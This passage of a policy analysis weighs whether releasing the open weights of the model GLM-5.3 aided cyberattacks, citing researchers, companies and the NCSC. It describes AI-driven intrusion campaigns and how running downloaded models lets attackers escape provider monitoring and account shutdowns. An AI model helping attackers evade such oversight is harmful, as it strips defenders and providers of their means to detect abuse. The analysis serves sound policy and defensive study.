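When attackers can run a model themselves, according to Vehent, defenders also lose the ability to have a provider cut off their access. In 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI closed accounts belonging to five state-linked groups. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted more than forty malicious networks, and Anthropic has shut down a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. These actions were possible only because the attackers were using a company's services.

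The ARTEX cases support this argument for open-weight models in general, but less so for GLM-5.3. The attackers relied mainly on DeepSeek's model and could have continued with it if Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3's weights private. It is also unclear whether they ran GLM-5.3 from downloaded weights. Z.ai and other companies sell access to it, and the attackers were also using Grok, which xAI sells as a hosted service. If they used GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's servers, they could have done so even if the weights had never been released.

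GLM-5.3's distinctive skill may take longer to show up in attacks. Lambert says of the Firefox attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 that a working browser exploit is only one part of a crime, because the attacker also has to get people to visit the page, avoid detection and turn the stolen data into money. These obstacles make the exploit less immediately alarming, but criminals have been solving them for decades.

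### Lambert's "more or less fine"

Besides noting the lack of attacks, Lambert wrote on 6 October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April as an open-weight model. He expected more incidents, but "an acceleration" rather than a sudden jump in risk. He thought the people warning about open weights had made a testable prediction that was on course to be proved wrong.

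He later collected examples from April to check whether anyone had predicted a catastrophe. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos if attackers had the model. Anthropic had written that if such abilities spread, the consequences "could be severe". Wiblin's statement is the easiest of the three to test, and so far it looks too strong. Anthropic's is so hedged that two quiet months are little evidence against it.

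By 30 October Lambert was less confident. So many critical vulnerabilities had appeared that month, including some in GitLab, that people were calling it "Black October". Hackers had apparently stolen billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, although Lambert considered that industry a poor guide because people have always robbed it. He largely stood by his post but wrote that he was "nervous about it" and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period of repair.

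He took reports of strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system was working. They could equally be a sign that it had little capacity left.

"Acceleration" has proved more accurate than "fine". In November, the NCSC similarly described attackers using familiar tools against old weaknesses, but much faster. But a large enough acceleration is a serious harm in itself. VAPOR PANDA's operator ran 1,500 commands an hour, the pace of nearly 40 people, and old methods used at that speed would still threaten a hospital with one part-time security administrator.

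### Does openness help defenders?

Lambert thinks it does, as do DeepLearning.AI founder Andrew Ng and the signatories of an August open letter on open weights. Z.ai made the same argument at launch, writing on X that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and that it also needs an open shield, Axios reported.

Some evidence supports their view, such as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. In June the security company Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* also points out that a cheaper model lets a company check more of its code for hidden flaws.

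Most companies, however, could get this help from the hosted model. The organisations that need the weights, such as banks, hospitals, government departments and incident response teams, are important but a much smaller group than defenders as a whole.

David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker who gets a bad answer from a model can try again, but a hospital that lets an agent change its network settings may have to live with the agent's mistakes. Fixes also take weeks or months to reach users, while attackers can use a new model the day they download it.

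The defensive benefit of GLM-5.3's weights is about as hard to measure from public information as the harm. Nobody has published a count of attacks the model helped prevent.

### Would the skill have spread anyway?

Supporters of open release also argue that nobody can stop hacking skill from spreading, and for GLM-5.3 they are largely right. Attackers had DeepSeek V4.1-Flash by September, and on 4 November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was still good at writing exploits even without its security training. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed, attackers would probably have had something similar within a few months.

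A few months can still help defenders, although they fixed only a small share of the flaws they found during their head start with Mythos Preview. The argument that a competitor will release a similar model anyway also works better for one company than for all of them together. Z.ai and DeepSeek can each correctly say this about the other, but if both act on it, the cyber capabilities spread because each expected the other to spread them. A developer that takes the risk seriously therefore has more reason to seek an agreement with its competitors than to hold back alone.

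### Preparing defences instead of denying access

The security researcher Joshua Saxe took a different position six weeks before GLM-5.3 appeared, arguing in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that the outcome depends on who adopts the new tools, how, and how fast. He thinks defenders have the advantage in principle because there are more of them, they have more computing power, and they can check software with AI before they release it. He therefore thinks companies should offer their best cyber models widely as hosted services, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. He would also like American developers to publish more weights.

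Saxe adds that skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation, so AI helps them less than it helps defenders. AI had been able to write convincing phishing messages for several years, and attackers had not transformed their operations with it. This was a fair reading of the evidence in July, but the autumn's attacks weaken it because groups changed how they work within months of getting a new tool.

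He also expected attackers to avoid relying heavily on closed models, where specialised teams would watch for them and block them. The attackers in the ARTEX cases did rely mainly on an open-weight model, but the Korean attackers also used Grok, and VAPOR PANDA's second model was commercial. Monitoring apparently does not deter every attacker, which gives investigators a better chance of catching those who use monitored models.

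The NCSC's advice fits Saxe's approach well. The NCSC found that established security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. An organisation that checks who is asking for a record, replaces old keys and limits what each application may do is protected against an ARTEX attack, whichever model it uses. Organisations have known this for years, but many still don't do it. Advice to prepare can replace restrictions on models only if organisations follow it, and those least likely to follow it are also the easiest targets for a cheap automated attack.

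On this evidence, keeping the GLM-5.3 weights private would have done little to prevent the known attacks. That does not fully justify publishing them when Z.ai did, because in August it could not know which attacks would come and had shown nobody what its review found. The exploits GLM-5.3 is unusually good at writing may also matter more in later attacks than they have so far.

### Who gains from each position

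Nearly all the participants in the debate would benefit if their side won. OpenAI and Anthropic can lose customers to free models with similar capabilities, while Z.ai relies on open releases to win foreign customers.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours more caution, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips people need to run downloaded models, so it gains buyers when there are more open models. Ng invests in young AI companies, which save money when good models are free. Lambert has built open models at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and covers them closely in his newsletter. Saxe has worked on AI security at Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models.

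Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, said the clearest reason for open models is to keep power over the technology from concentrating in a few hands. Someone who considers this important enough could favour releasing GLM-5.3's weights even if the release caused more attacks than it prevented.

### What the US government has considered

*Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in early August, before GLM-5.3 came out, the US government was considering a ban on open-weight AI. The timing was awkward because Hugging Face had just relied on an open-weight model.

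Pressure for federal action grew over the following weeks. R Street Institute's *Freer is Safer* (2026), a commentary from a free-market think tank, describes a growing coalition of technology companies, security experts and officials who wanted the government to respond to the Hugging Face break-in and to allegedly Iranian-backed attacks on water utilities. The government had evidently not settled the question by October, when both sides were still arguing over a ban.

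The US government's published responses to GLM-5.3 and the attacks include CAISI's September assessment of the model and the FBI's warnings. Neither restricts what anyone may publish or download.

The effects of a ban would depend on its form. If the government barred American companies from publishing weights, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot would be unaffected, and Saxe considers it very risky for American developers to abandon the open-weight market to others. If it barred American companies from using or hosting Chinese models, the next company in Hugging Face's position would lose the tool that helped Hugging Face, while groups like VAPOR PANDA could keep using their own copies.

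Rules for companies that host open-weight models would be narrower. The government could require these companies to screen requests, keep logs and verify customers who want help with exploits, much as OpenAI and Anthropic already do. This would restore some of the monitoring lost when a developer publishes its weights, at least for attackers who rent access to a model in the United States. It would not stop an attacker who runs the model on a private machine or, as Google has seen, on the victim's computer.
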